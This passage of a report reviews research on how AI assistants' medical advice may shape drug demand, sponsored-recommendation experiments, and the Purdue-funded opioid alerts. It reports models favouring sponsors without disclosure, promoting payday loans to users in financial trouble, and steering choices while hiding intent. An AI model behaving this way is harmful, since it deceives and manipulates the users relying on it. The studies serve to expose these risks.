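| Question | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

On the open question, 25 of the 41 models recommended the drug in all three answers to the clinician and in none of the three to the patient. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini consistently recommended it to the clinician, the caregiver and the patient.

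The comparison is flawed because the clinician's version always names the diagnosis, while most of the caregivers' and patients' versions only describe symptoms. But this is unlikely to explain most of the gap for lisdexamfetamine. When the same patient asked about medication, 79% of answers recommended it, so most of the models could connect the description with the drug. Low ratings of the drug don't explain the gap either. Twenty of the models that never offered it to the patient unprompted gave it an average rating of +2.2 for that same patient in the rating test.

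The effect on demand would therefore depend on what patients ask. If three-quarters of them asked the open question and the rest asked about medication, about 33% would hear of the drug. If half asked about medication, nearly 49% would. An advertisement that prompted people to ask an assistant about medication could raise demand even if the assistant's answers to each question stayed the same.

It isn't obvious which group gets the better advice. Patients who never hear of the only approved drug can't ask a doctor about it. But people with other eating disorders can also describe losing control of their eating, and a model that mistook one condition for another could suggest a harmful drug. Stimulants carry significant risks in bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, and the models rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for all three. The audit used textbook cases, so it doesn't show how often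 models would confuse these conditions.

Drugs that doctors normally hold in reserve show a similar gap. For OCD, about 84% of answers to clinicians recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone, compared with 13% to 19% of answers to patients and caregivers. Nearly all answers that mentioned these drugs presented them as additions for patients whose first treatment had not worked well enough. For generalised anxiety, 539 of the 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, warned of dependence, set a time limit or said it was not a first choice.

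The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, and in 66% of answers to clinicians. Only 11% of all answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a professional could itself raise demand, because a patient who books an appointment may leave with a prescription even if the assistant named no drug.

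### Brand names and familiar apps

The models used brand names more often with patients than with clinicians. For each drug, the table shows what share of the answers naming it used its best-known brand name, with or without the generic name.

| Drug | Brand | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | Zoloft | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole | Abilify | 13% | 31% | 37% |
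| Lisdexamfetamine | Vyvanse | 67% | 85% | 85% |

In a third of the answers that named lisdexamfetamine to patients or caregivers, "Vyvanse" appeared without the generic name.

A few products also dominated the advice about apps. When asked about apps, the models recommended the meditation apps Headspace and Calm for all 19 cases, including those that needed no treatment. One of the two was the most common recommendation in seven cases. For ordinary stress, Headspace appeared in 84% of answers to the question about apps but only 6.5% of answers to the open question.

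Flathers and colleagues cannot tell whether marketing caused the difference in brand names or whether the models choose names that lay readers are more likely to know, such as Zoloft rather than sertraline. The second explanation seems simpler for sertraline and aripiprazole, because their patents expired years ago and their makers now have little reason to promote them. Old advertising could still have contributed by making the brand names familiar. Headspace and Calm are popular and well funded, so they probably appear often in training text whether or not anyone has tried to influence the models. Unlike this audit, experiments that deliberately add a paid preference can isolate its effect.

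The brand names probably affect sales less than the table suggests. In the US, a patient who asks for Zoloft will usually get generic sertraline, because pharmacists can substitute it and insurers encourage them to. But users can subscribe to a meditation app without going through a doctor or insurer, so a leaning toward Headspace could lead to subscriptions much more directly.

The main limitation of all these results is that the researchers queried the models directly, with one message and no further instructions. Consumer products such as ChatGPT add the developer's instructions, memory of past conversations and often a web search, any of which could change the answer. All the questions were also in American English and sent from American accounts, which may be why 30% of answers about medication cited the FDA and almost none cited another country's regulator.

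### Uses and contraindications in the text models learn from

A leaning can arise from training text without anyone intending it. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared how often reference text names a drug's uses with how often it names its contraindications, the conditions in which patients should not take it. For example, the common antibiotic ciprofloxacin can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis. For each of 574 drugs, they drew three uses and three contraindications from a medical database, then searched for these conditions in the drug's Wikipedia article, in 40 research abstracts from PubMed, and in FDA labels, the official prescribing information.

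| Text | Uses named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| Full FDA labels (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

All the percentages are low partly because the search counted only the name of the specific condition, so "liver disease" did not count as cirrhosis. Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts each named uses about twice as often as contraindications, while FDA labels named both about equally often. The gap therefore seems to come from what encyclopedia editors and researchers choose to write about, not from the contraindications being too obscure to record.

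Small models with freely downloadable weights followed the same pattern. Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on uses rose from 32% for the smallest model to 50% for the largest, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%. Two small models from other developers, OLMo-2 and Granite-3.1, also did much better on uses than on contraindications in a harder version of the test.

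This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not examine the models' training data. Missing text is also not the whole explanation, because even when Wikipedia mentioned the fact, the largest Qwen model answered 84% of questions about uses correctly but only 40% of those about contraindications. The researchers suggest that warnings may be harder to learn because articles state a drug's uses near the top and leave warnings in long lists.

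The tests did not include any frontier models, which are much larger and may have learned contraindications from other sources. Models in the 41-model audit often warned about benzodiazepines, which shows that current models can flag some well-known risks, but these warnings are little evidence of whether they can flag rarer ones.

If an assistant were more accurate about a drug's uses than about its contraindications, it would lean toward the drug for some patients who should avoid it. Many contraindications affect few people, so total sales might hardly change, but the harm to those people could be serious.

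### When models write the whole treatment plan

The 41-model audit did not compare the models with doctors, but a study of the cost of care did. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes how a team led by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a treatment plan, which the researchers compared with the treating doctor's. The AI plans cost $314 a visit on average at Medicare rates, against $97 for the doctors' plans, and included nearly twice as many new medications.

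Tests and referrals accounted for most of the difference in cost between the models and the doctors, in roughly equal parts. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that doctors ordered no tests in 66.5% of the visits, and that the general-purpose models added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the model. The average cost per visit ranged from $209 to $599 across models. Telling the models to be cost-conscious narrowed the gap with the doctors but did not close it.

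The doctors had seen the patients, but the models had only the notes. A doctor may decide against a test or drug after examining someone and not record why, and a thorough model could easily suggest it. Some of the additions were also good ideas. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the doctor had left out. The study's evidence that models recommend more care than doctors do is therefore stronger than its evidence that the extra care is wasteful.

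### How the wording of a question changes the answer

People with the same condition may also get different answers because they word their questions differently. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions that differed only in whether the wording was positive or negative, such as asking whether a treatment was safe or dangerous for a condition. Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of clinical trials.

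When a model was asked the same positively worded question twice, its two answers agreed about the evidence 76.2% of the time. When one question was worded positively and the other negatively, agreement fell to 72.0%. Negative wording added about four percentage points to a baseline disagreement rate of 24%. The effect was larger in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing the same view, and about the same for plain and technical language.

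The agreement rates do not show which way the answers moved. If assistants tend to go along with the view a question implies, hopeful users would get more favorable answers about a drug than worried users. These effects would partly cancel out across a population with mixed opinions, but not if an advertisement or a frightening news story had led most users to ask in the same way. Sensitivity to wording would then amplify an existing swing in opinion rather than create a new leaning.

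Yun and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues in which changes in a message's tone, sentence structure and demographic details shifted models' treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average.

Patients can also state their preferences openly, but this may not override a model's default. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) asked four models to rate how aggressive their recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Stating a preference, such as quality of life over a longer life, moved the scores by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, although the paper's text gives 3% to 7%.

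Basu's study is a small pilot. Each model's default comes from one answer to each of two cases, and the models scored their own recommendations. The study suggests a useful way to measure differences between models, but its ranking may not hold for other cases or newer versions of the models.

### When models hold back and when they name drugs

Some of these findings seem to conflict with the caution that Chen and colleagues found in the Sichuan chatbot and six other models. Part of the conflict comes from how the two audits classify answers. Suppose an answer suggests sertraline but warns about side effects and advises seeing a doctor first. Flathers and colleagues would count it as a recommendation, but Chen and colleagues would not count it as a clean recommendation because it includes a caution. The same answer can therefore make an assistant look cautious in one audit and ready to name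 drugs in the other.

The rest probably comes from the task the model is given. When a patient asks an open question, the model can recommend therapy or a visit to a doctor without mentioning drugs. That is harder when the question is about medication, even though "no" is an acceptable answer. A model writing a treatment plan may be more inclined to include anything that could be useful. The same may apply when it acts as the doctor, as ERNIE Bot did when it overprescribed to simulated patients.

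Research on unnecessary tests supports this explanation. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports on an Israeli study in which chatbots could identify unnecessary tests but did worse where experts disagreed. According to Ynet's *Asking the Chat Whether to Get Tested?* (2026, in Hebrew), six models correctly advised against testing in most scenarios. Yet every system in the cost study added tests that the doctors had not ordered. The two studies used different cases and probably different models, but a model may well identify a test as unnecessary when asked about it directly and still include it in a plan.

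The 41-model audit contains a similar inconsistency. When a question named a type of treatment, 136 of the 777 options that models commonly recommended had an average rating below zero as an initial choice, compared with only 8 of 239 for the open question. Many of these low-rated options were procedures or second-line drugs that the models recommended only for patients who had not improved, so the ratings did not always contradict the recommendations. But a patient who skims the answer may remember the drug's name and miss the restriction on its use.

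It is less clear how long a model stays cautious when a patient pushes back. The Israeli study did not test this. One of its researchers, the family doctor Dean Ariel, told Ynet that models have become much better at keeping to their advice when they detect a danger, but that users can still persuade them eventually. Most of the audits described here used a single question, so they could miss a leaning that appears only after a patient has asked for the same drug several times.

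## Experiments with sponsored recommendations

A recommendation is sponsored if the product's seller has paid for it or is favoured by the operator, the company that runs the assistant. In experiments, one labelled advertisement changed which drug several models chose, and people often picked the book an assistant was promoting. No experiment has yet measured whether sponsored answers change prescriptions.

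### A drug advertisement before the question

A team from Harvard and Mount Sinai tested whether a drug advertisement could change which treatment a model recommends. Doctors wrote 33 cases, and 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose one of four drugs for each patient. In the test conditions, a passage clearly labelled as a paid advertisement came just before the case. It described the product but contained no instruction to recommend it.

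The study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French-language account of it, reports more than 258,000 queries. The share of answers choosing the promoted drug rose from 35% to 47.6% with the advertisement, according to both this account and Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026).

The effect varied widely between developers. The promoted drug's share of answers rose by more than 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models in the test showed no net effect. In four of the combinations tested, the advertisement raised the drug's share of answers from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. The tests used model versions available in February 2026, and later ones may respond differently.

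The advertisement shifted the models' recommendations from one acceptable option to another, so a doctor who checked a single answer would have found nothing wrong. It did not lead models to recommend an unproven supplement or an unsuitable treatment. This resembles the business stealing between statin brands, but the main experiment could not have shown an increase in treatment, because the models had to choose a drug in every case.

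Only 29.9% of answers mentioned the advertisement, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. When models explained their choice in their own words, they repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments if they had chosen the promoted drug and 19.4% if they had not. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because a model that recommends a drug will tend to mention its advantages anyway. A fairer comparison would be with models that chose the same drug without seeing the advertisement.

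The researchers put the advertisement in the model's input. Advertisements that a company shows next to an answer but keeps out of that input can't change the answer in this way, although they may still influence the user. Even then, an assistant that searches the web could read promotional text that nobody paid the operator to include.

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

An operator can also tell the model to favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with 23 models acting as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions, which a user would not normally see, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

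Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a second test, the user asked to book a flight that was not sponsored. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average 65% of the answers that did so did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight in the first test, but when it mentioned one in the second, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, mentioned the drug advertisement more often than any other model, perhaps because that advertisement was labeled and appeared next to the question.

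The third experiment included a harmful product, payday loans. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, but every other model shown in the results did so at least 60% of the time. In the drug study, by contrast, advertising did not lead models to recommend unsuitable treatments. The instruction to promote may explain the difference, or models may be more careful about medicine than about loans. Testing the same instruction with an unsuitable drug would help show which explanation is right.

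### A replication, and a way for users to resist

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The researchers then tested whether adding a short request to the user's message would counter the sponsorship.

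| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

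The last request worked best, but the table may not be the reason. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well in the open models, and the experiment did not test asking for a table alone.

Patients choosing a drug rarely have such a simple rule. Asking for the cheapest option could work for close substitutes, but not for drugs that differ in their benefits and side effects. The request to disregard sponsorship is more relevant to patients because it does not mention price, but they would have to suspect sponsorship before they thought to make that request.

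The baseline of 46.9% depends on which model judged the answers. Maier and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer recommended the sponsored flight, as Wu and colleagues had done. When two other models judged the same answers, the rates were 65% and 71%. The rates after the users' requests varied much less between judges, so the finding that users can resist the instruction is more reliable than the estimate of how often models follow it.

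The replication's figures for payday loans are less reliable. It reports that the open models promoted them in 95.8% of answers and the OpenAI models in every answer. But it counted any answer containing certain words, including "payday loan", so an answer warning against such loans would count as promotion. The researchers checked 30 answers by hand and concluded that this error affected fewer than 2% of answers. A sample of 30 is too small to support that, since even finding no errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 10%.

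In another test of GPT-3.5, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, whereas raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A model that gives little weight to price for wealthy users might do the same for a patient whose insurer pays.

### Shoppers choosing between two novels

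These experiments measure what models recommend. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues tested whether people follow such advice. They had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat for up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then say which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would want to buy. The novels had similar ratings and prices.

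The researchers told the assistant to favour one of the two books, chosen at random, by stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying. When the assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of participants chose it, compared with 34% when the assistant favoured *Kafka on the Shore*. The finding that 36% would have switched if the assistant had favoured the other book comes from this 36-point difference.

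The effect would be smaller for an assistant that was neutral before a payment. Werner and colleagues did not test a neutral assistant, but if its users' choices had fallen halfway between those of the two groups, steering would have changed the choices of about 18% of participants.

After the chat, 39% of participants did not report that the assistant had tried to influence them, even though the instructions had told everyone that it acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Reversing the steering changed the choice by about 30 points even among those who noticed the influence, compared with 45 among those who did not, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

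### A larger test with real books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people who often read e-books choose one to keep from a large catalogue, whereas Werner and colleagues' participants neither paid for a book nor received one. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books in the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to an assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

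| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

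The accuracy scores include people who noticed no bias as zeros. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so listing the sponsored books first made little difference. The large increase came from what the assistant wrote about the books. All five models had similar effects, including those from the developers whose models differed so much in the drug study. The instructions may explain this, because Salvi and colleagues told the models to persuade, while the models shown the drug advertisement could choose whether to.

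Labels and a warning lowered the rate of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still be useful, since the data are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, but more than half of the participants who received the warning chose a sponsored book. An assistant that hid its sales pitch was less persuasive than one that didn't, but it still raised sponsored choices by nearly 14 points over neutral descriptions.

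Participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion had created real interest in the books. With hundreds of sponsored titles available, an assistant may also have found one that suited the reader. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so most had little reason to resist the advice.

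### From books to medicines

Experiments with hypothetical purchases, or with free books that most people value at less than a dollar, can show that an assistant's wording shapes preferences between products people know little about. Many patients choosing between two similar antidepressants know little about either. They may also trust the assistant more than shoppers trust what they know is a sales tool.

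Patients choosing a drug have more at stake than people choosing a book, and they may have tried the drug before or heard about it from a relative. They also need a doctor's agreement, and their insurer may make one drug much cheaper than another. The book experiments are therefore evidence about the first step, how an assistant's answer affects what people prefer, and the effect on prescriptions should be much smaller. Choosing an over-the-counter drug or an app is more like choosing a book.

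The experiments also asked participants to pick one book from at least two, so the results are better evidence about a brand's share of sales than about demand for a whole class of drugs. They do not measure whether an assistant could persuade someone who was content without treatment to seek it, or persuade a patient to stop taking a drug.

### Advertising in current assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Maier and colleagues cite reports that within six weeks the ads were earning revenue at a rate of roughly $100 million a year. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to pharmaphorum's *Pharma's search loophole is a preview of what comes next*.

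IQVIA's *AI advertising is coming to healthcare* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI was relaxing its rules on health advertising and would review some healthcare advertisers case by case. Several healthcare categories remained prohibited, and OpenAI's published policies did not yet reflect the change. IQVIA sells data and marketing services to drug companies, so it has an interest in the new market.

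Google has moved further, confirming in June a small test of healthcare advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search. Adthena's *Pharma in Google AI Mode* found no prescription brands among 50,000 advertisements. The test excluded advertisements with text disclaimers, which prescription brands rely on to give required safety information. By October, Google had told the trade magazine Adweek that advertisements in AI Mode and AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, now included "certain pharmaceutical products", as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*.

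There is little evidence that assistants include paid recommendations for medicines in their answers, as distinct from showing advertisements beside them. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of the research, found only two consumer-health studies of commercial structure or repeated selection of brands, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. Two studies can't rule out such steering, and research in other fields has found that models favour particular suppliers, for example when writing code.

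*PILA* (2026) presents a method for inserting advertisements smoothly into a model's answers. In one example, the answer to a question about "liver qi stagnation", a concept in traditional Chinese medicine, includes a promotion for a liver supplement. Users probably find it harder to notice and discount an advertisement that reads naturally.

### Drug makers' efforts to be named

A drug company can also try to influence answers without paying the operator, by changing what models find on the web. Marketing firms encourage this. Artefact's *Health AI Assistants* warns drug makers that assistants are likely to answer a question about allergy relief with the generic name cetirizine, not a brand, which could waste years of advertising. The size of the audience is part of the appeal. In a January 2026 survey described in EMARKETER's *AI citations reward pharma brands with stronger consumer visibility,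 name recognition*, four in ten consumers who look things up with AI tools used them to research drugs.

The firms disagree about what works. EMARKETER links frequent citation to brands that consumers already know, while Ronn Torossian argues in *Pharma spent 8 billion on TV* that television spending no longer predicts how AI systems rank drug companies. Torossian's claim deserves caution because it comes from a public relations firm's research and leads into advice for drug companies. Models seem to favour familiar drug brands without any payment, as Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, but the effects of fame and advertising are hard to separate.

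Experiments with consumer products suggest how such a contest might develop. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three commercial models always recommended well-known brands when the products looked identical, but not when there was any sign of a difference in quality. Marketing text that cited an authority's endorsement could also lead the models to recommend other brands, and had the same effect as adding 0.17 points to a product's rating. The benefit almost disappeared when every brand used such text, but brands that did not use it when their rivals did received no recommendations. Advertisements for rival statins similarly cancelled each other out. A generic drug with no company promoting it might fare worst, unless the model gives weight to its price.

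Chatbots' health answers already point users to sellers' material. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Clinics market stem cell treatments for all three conditions. A chatbot can direct users to a clinic's web page even if the clinic's owners never thought about chatbots.

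### How US law treats a paid mention

Section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and its regulations set the main rules on prescription drug advertising. Public Citizen's *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* asks the FDA to use these rules to end direct-to-consumer advertising. The rules require a drug's advertisements to include its main risks and balance them fairly against its benefits. This duty applies to the drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor, and covers advertisements that it issues or causes someone else to issue.

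A labelled advertisement next to an answer clearly falls under these rules. If a manufacturer paid an operator to favour its drug within answers, those answers would probably count as its advertisements too, and each would need the risk information. Compliance would be difficult because the model writes new text for every user. The model might also suggest the drug for a use the FDA has not approved. Doctors may prescribe drugs for such uses, but companies generally may not promote those uses. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations* (2024) proposes a way to detect such promotion in a model's output.

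The rules cover much less when the manufacturer has not paid for the mention. An operator might favour a drug because an online pharmacy pays the operator a commission, or a model might repeat claims from a company's website. The company remains responsible for its own pages, but probably not for an independent assistant's summary of them. Social media has a similar gap. Drug Topics (2025) quotes researchers who found that federal rules focus on paid advertisements and apply only in limited ways to users' promotional posts.

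The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against the operator under a broader ban on deceptive practices. Wu and colleagues note that the ban covers rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments, and that the FTC brought such a case against a loan comparison site in 2020. The same objection would apply to an assistant that secretly favoured a paying drug company. Werner and colleagues argue that the FTC should issue specific guidance for chatbots, as it did for search engines in 2002.

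Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer in most states meets its duty to warn about a prescription drug's risks by giving adequate warnings to the doctor, who can weigh them for the individual patient. If a paid recommendation led a patient to request a drug and the patient suffered a known side effect, the manufacturer could argue that it had warned the doctor who prescribed it. New Jersey's highest court made an exception in 1999 for drugs advertised directly to consumers, but few other states have followed it.

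The doctrine is a defence for manufacturers against claims that they failed to warn. It does not make a deceptive advertisement legal, and it does not clearly protect the assistant's operator. It also assumes that a doctor exercises independent judgement, which is less convincing when a clinician only reviews an online questionnaire. It doesn't apply to most over-the-counter drugs, because people can buy them without a doctor's involvement.

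Patients' lawsuits are unlikely to expose a hidden payment that only shifts patients between equally safe drugs, because the patients would have no injury to sue over beyond any extra cost. The drug advertisement in the Harvard and Mount Sinai study changed this kind of choice. Regulators or prosecutors would have to find the payment, as they did when a medical records company took money to promote opioids to doctors.

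## Practice Fusion and the paid opioid alerts

In July 2016, medical records software from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, began showing American doctors alerts about their patients' pain. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had paid for the alerts, and its marketing staff had helped design them. The scheme ran until spring 2019 and, unlike the experiments with sponsored recommendations, reached real patients. In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*.

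Most of the detail comes from two court documents. Practice Fusion admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The department's *Information* (2020), which sets out the charges, adds evidence from inside Purdue, but it is the prosecutors' account, and Practice Fusion did not admit all of it.

### What Purdue paid for

Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free, and drug companies paid it to create alerts. Its talks with Purdue began in autumn 2013. One early idea was to screen patients for a history of substance abuse before they started long-term opioid treatment, but the companies did not pursue it. By March 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could counteract this.

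Purdue wanted to sell more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a higher risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. The potential new users in the pitch were patients who had never taken an opioid and patients already on immediate-release opioids. The alert would not name a brand, but Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it could profit from growth in the whole class. If its share had been small, most of that benefit would have gone to its rivals.

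Both companies forecast the effect on sales. In April 2015, a Practice Fusion sales executive estimated that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. The executive told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and talk Purdue through it instead. In a summary that September, Purdue predicted that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids, but that it would earn only about $2 for each dollar it spent. The first forecast works out to $3,000 to $4,000 per patient and the second to about $90, so neither is a reliable guide to what the alerts achieved.

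The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue paid $959,700, made up of $815,100 for work on the alerts and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. It split the cost equally among the marketing budgets of its three extended-release brands. In the contract, the companies agreed to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product.

Purdue's director of digital marketing, who was not a doctor, had already asked for changes to the design. In January the director proposed a tick box for doctors to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, because this might prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment later. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain, approved a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. According to the *Information*, the marketing team also chose the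 pain questionnaire, and the director had to approve the rules for when each alert appeared. In a list of concerns, a Purdue doctor wrote that the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids and that the programme "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

### What doctors saw

The finished programme had three alerts:

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
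2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about the severity of the pain and its effects on the patient.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, the third called for a follow-up plan.

The doctor filled in the plan from a drop-down menu of ten options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The menu was in alphabetical order and did not rank opioids above the other options. Any influence came from raising pain at visit after visit and presenting extended-release opioids as an ordinary choice.

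In mid-March 2016, nearly four months before the launch, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. Staff developing the alerts at both companies read it but did not build its recommendations into the design.

| The CDC's advice | The alerts |
|---|---|
| Prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic pain | Listed opioids on an equal footing with other treatments |
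| Start with immediate-release opioids | Listed both kinds together, even for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Listed them for patients with pain scores as low as 4, whatever they had tried before |

The alerts did not distinguish long-lasting pain from two unrelated short-lived problems, so a patient with a sprained ankle in May and a toothache in July could trigger the third alert.

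Most of the menu came from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Purdue's staff asked to add opioids to the menu. The article was not meant as a guide to treating chronic pain. It listed ways to limit misuse, such as screening patients for addiction and checking state prescription records, which the companies left out. Nothing on the menu was false, since doctors do use extended-release opioids for some patients, but it omitted the restrictions on who should get them.

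### How many prescriptions the alerts added

By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. Over the whole period they appeared about 230 million times. The *Information* in places describes this figure as the number of visits, but the company admitted only the number of alerts, and one visit could presumably trigger more than one.

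Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors concluded from this difference that the alerts had led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. The company did not admit that figure in the settlement, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) would require it to do so only if it broke the agreement and failed to correct the breach.

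The prosecutors' figure could be too high if they simply compared the two groups. The second and third alerts appeared only for patients with pain, and doctors who see more of these patients would prescribe more opioids anyway. Even 90,000 extra prescriptions would be only about one for every 2,500 alerts. A doctor who saw ten alerts each working day would have written about one extra prescription a year, and probably nobody would have noticed.

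Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, independently estimated the alerts' effect from Medicare records. They compared doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software in 2011 with doctors who had joined the same federal incentive programme using other companies' software. The two groups followed similar trends before 2015. From 2016 to 2018, the Practice Fusion group had 5.9% more claims a year for long-acting opioids than expected from the comparison group. From 2019 to 2021, after Practice Fusion had removed the alerts, the gap was 11.6%.

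The average effect doubled after the alerts ended because the average for the earlier period includes years when the gap was still small. The yearly estimates show the gap widening gradually while the alerts ran and then levelling off. Li and Zhou attribute the lasting gap to habits that doctors had formed. They also considered whether it came from addicted patients returning for more, but the number of patients receiving the drugs had risen while the supply per patient had not. The effect was also similar among doctors who had new patients because they had moved or changed employer.

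The study's main weakness is that doctors chose their own software. Those who picked a free product may have differed from other doctors in ways that mattered more as pressure to reduce opioid prescribing grew. The similar trends before 2015 make this less likely but do not rule it out.

Li and Zhou also found that 1% more Practice Fusion adopters in an area was associated with 0.48% more Medicare patients needing treatment for opioid abuse in 2020 and 2021. The alerts had only a modest effect on prescribing, so they can't explain all of that association. The CDC's review is better evidence that the extra prescriptions were harmful on balance. It found an increased risk of serious harm from long-term opioid use and too little evidence to establish a long-term benefit.

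### How the scheme came to light

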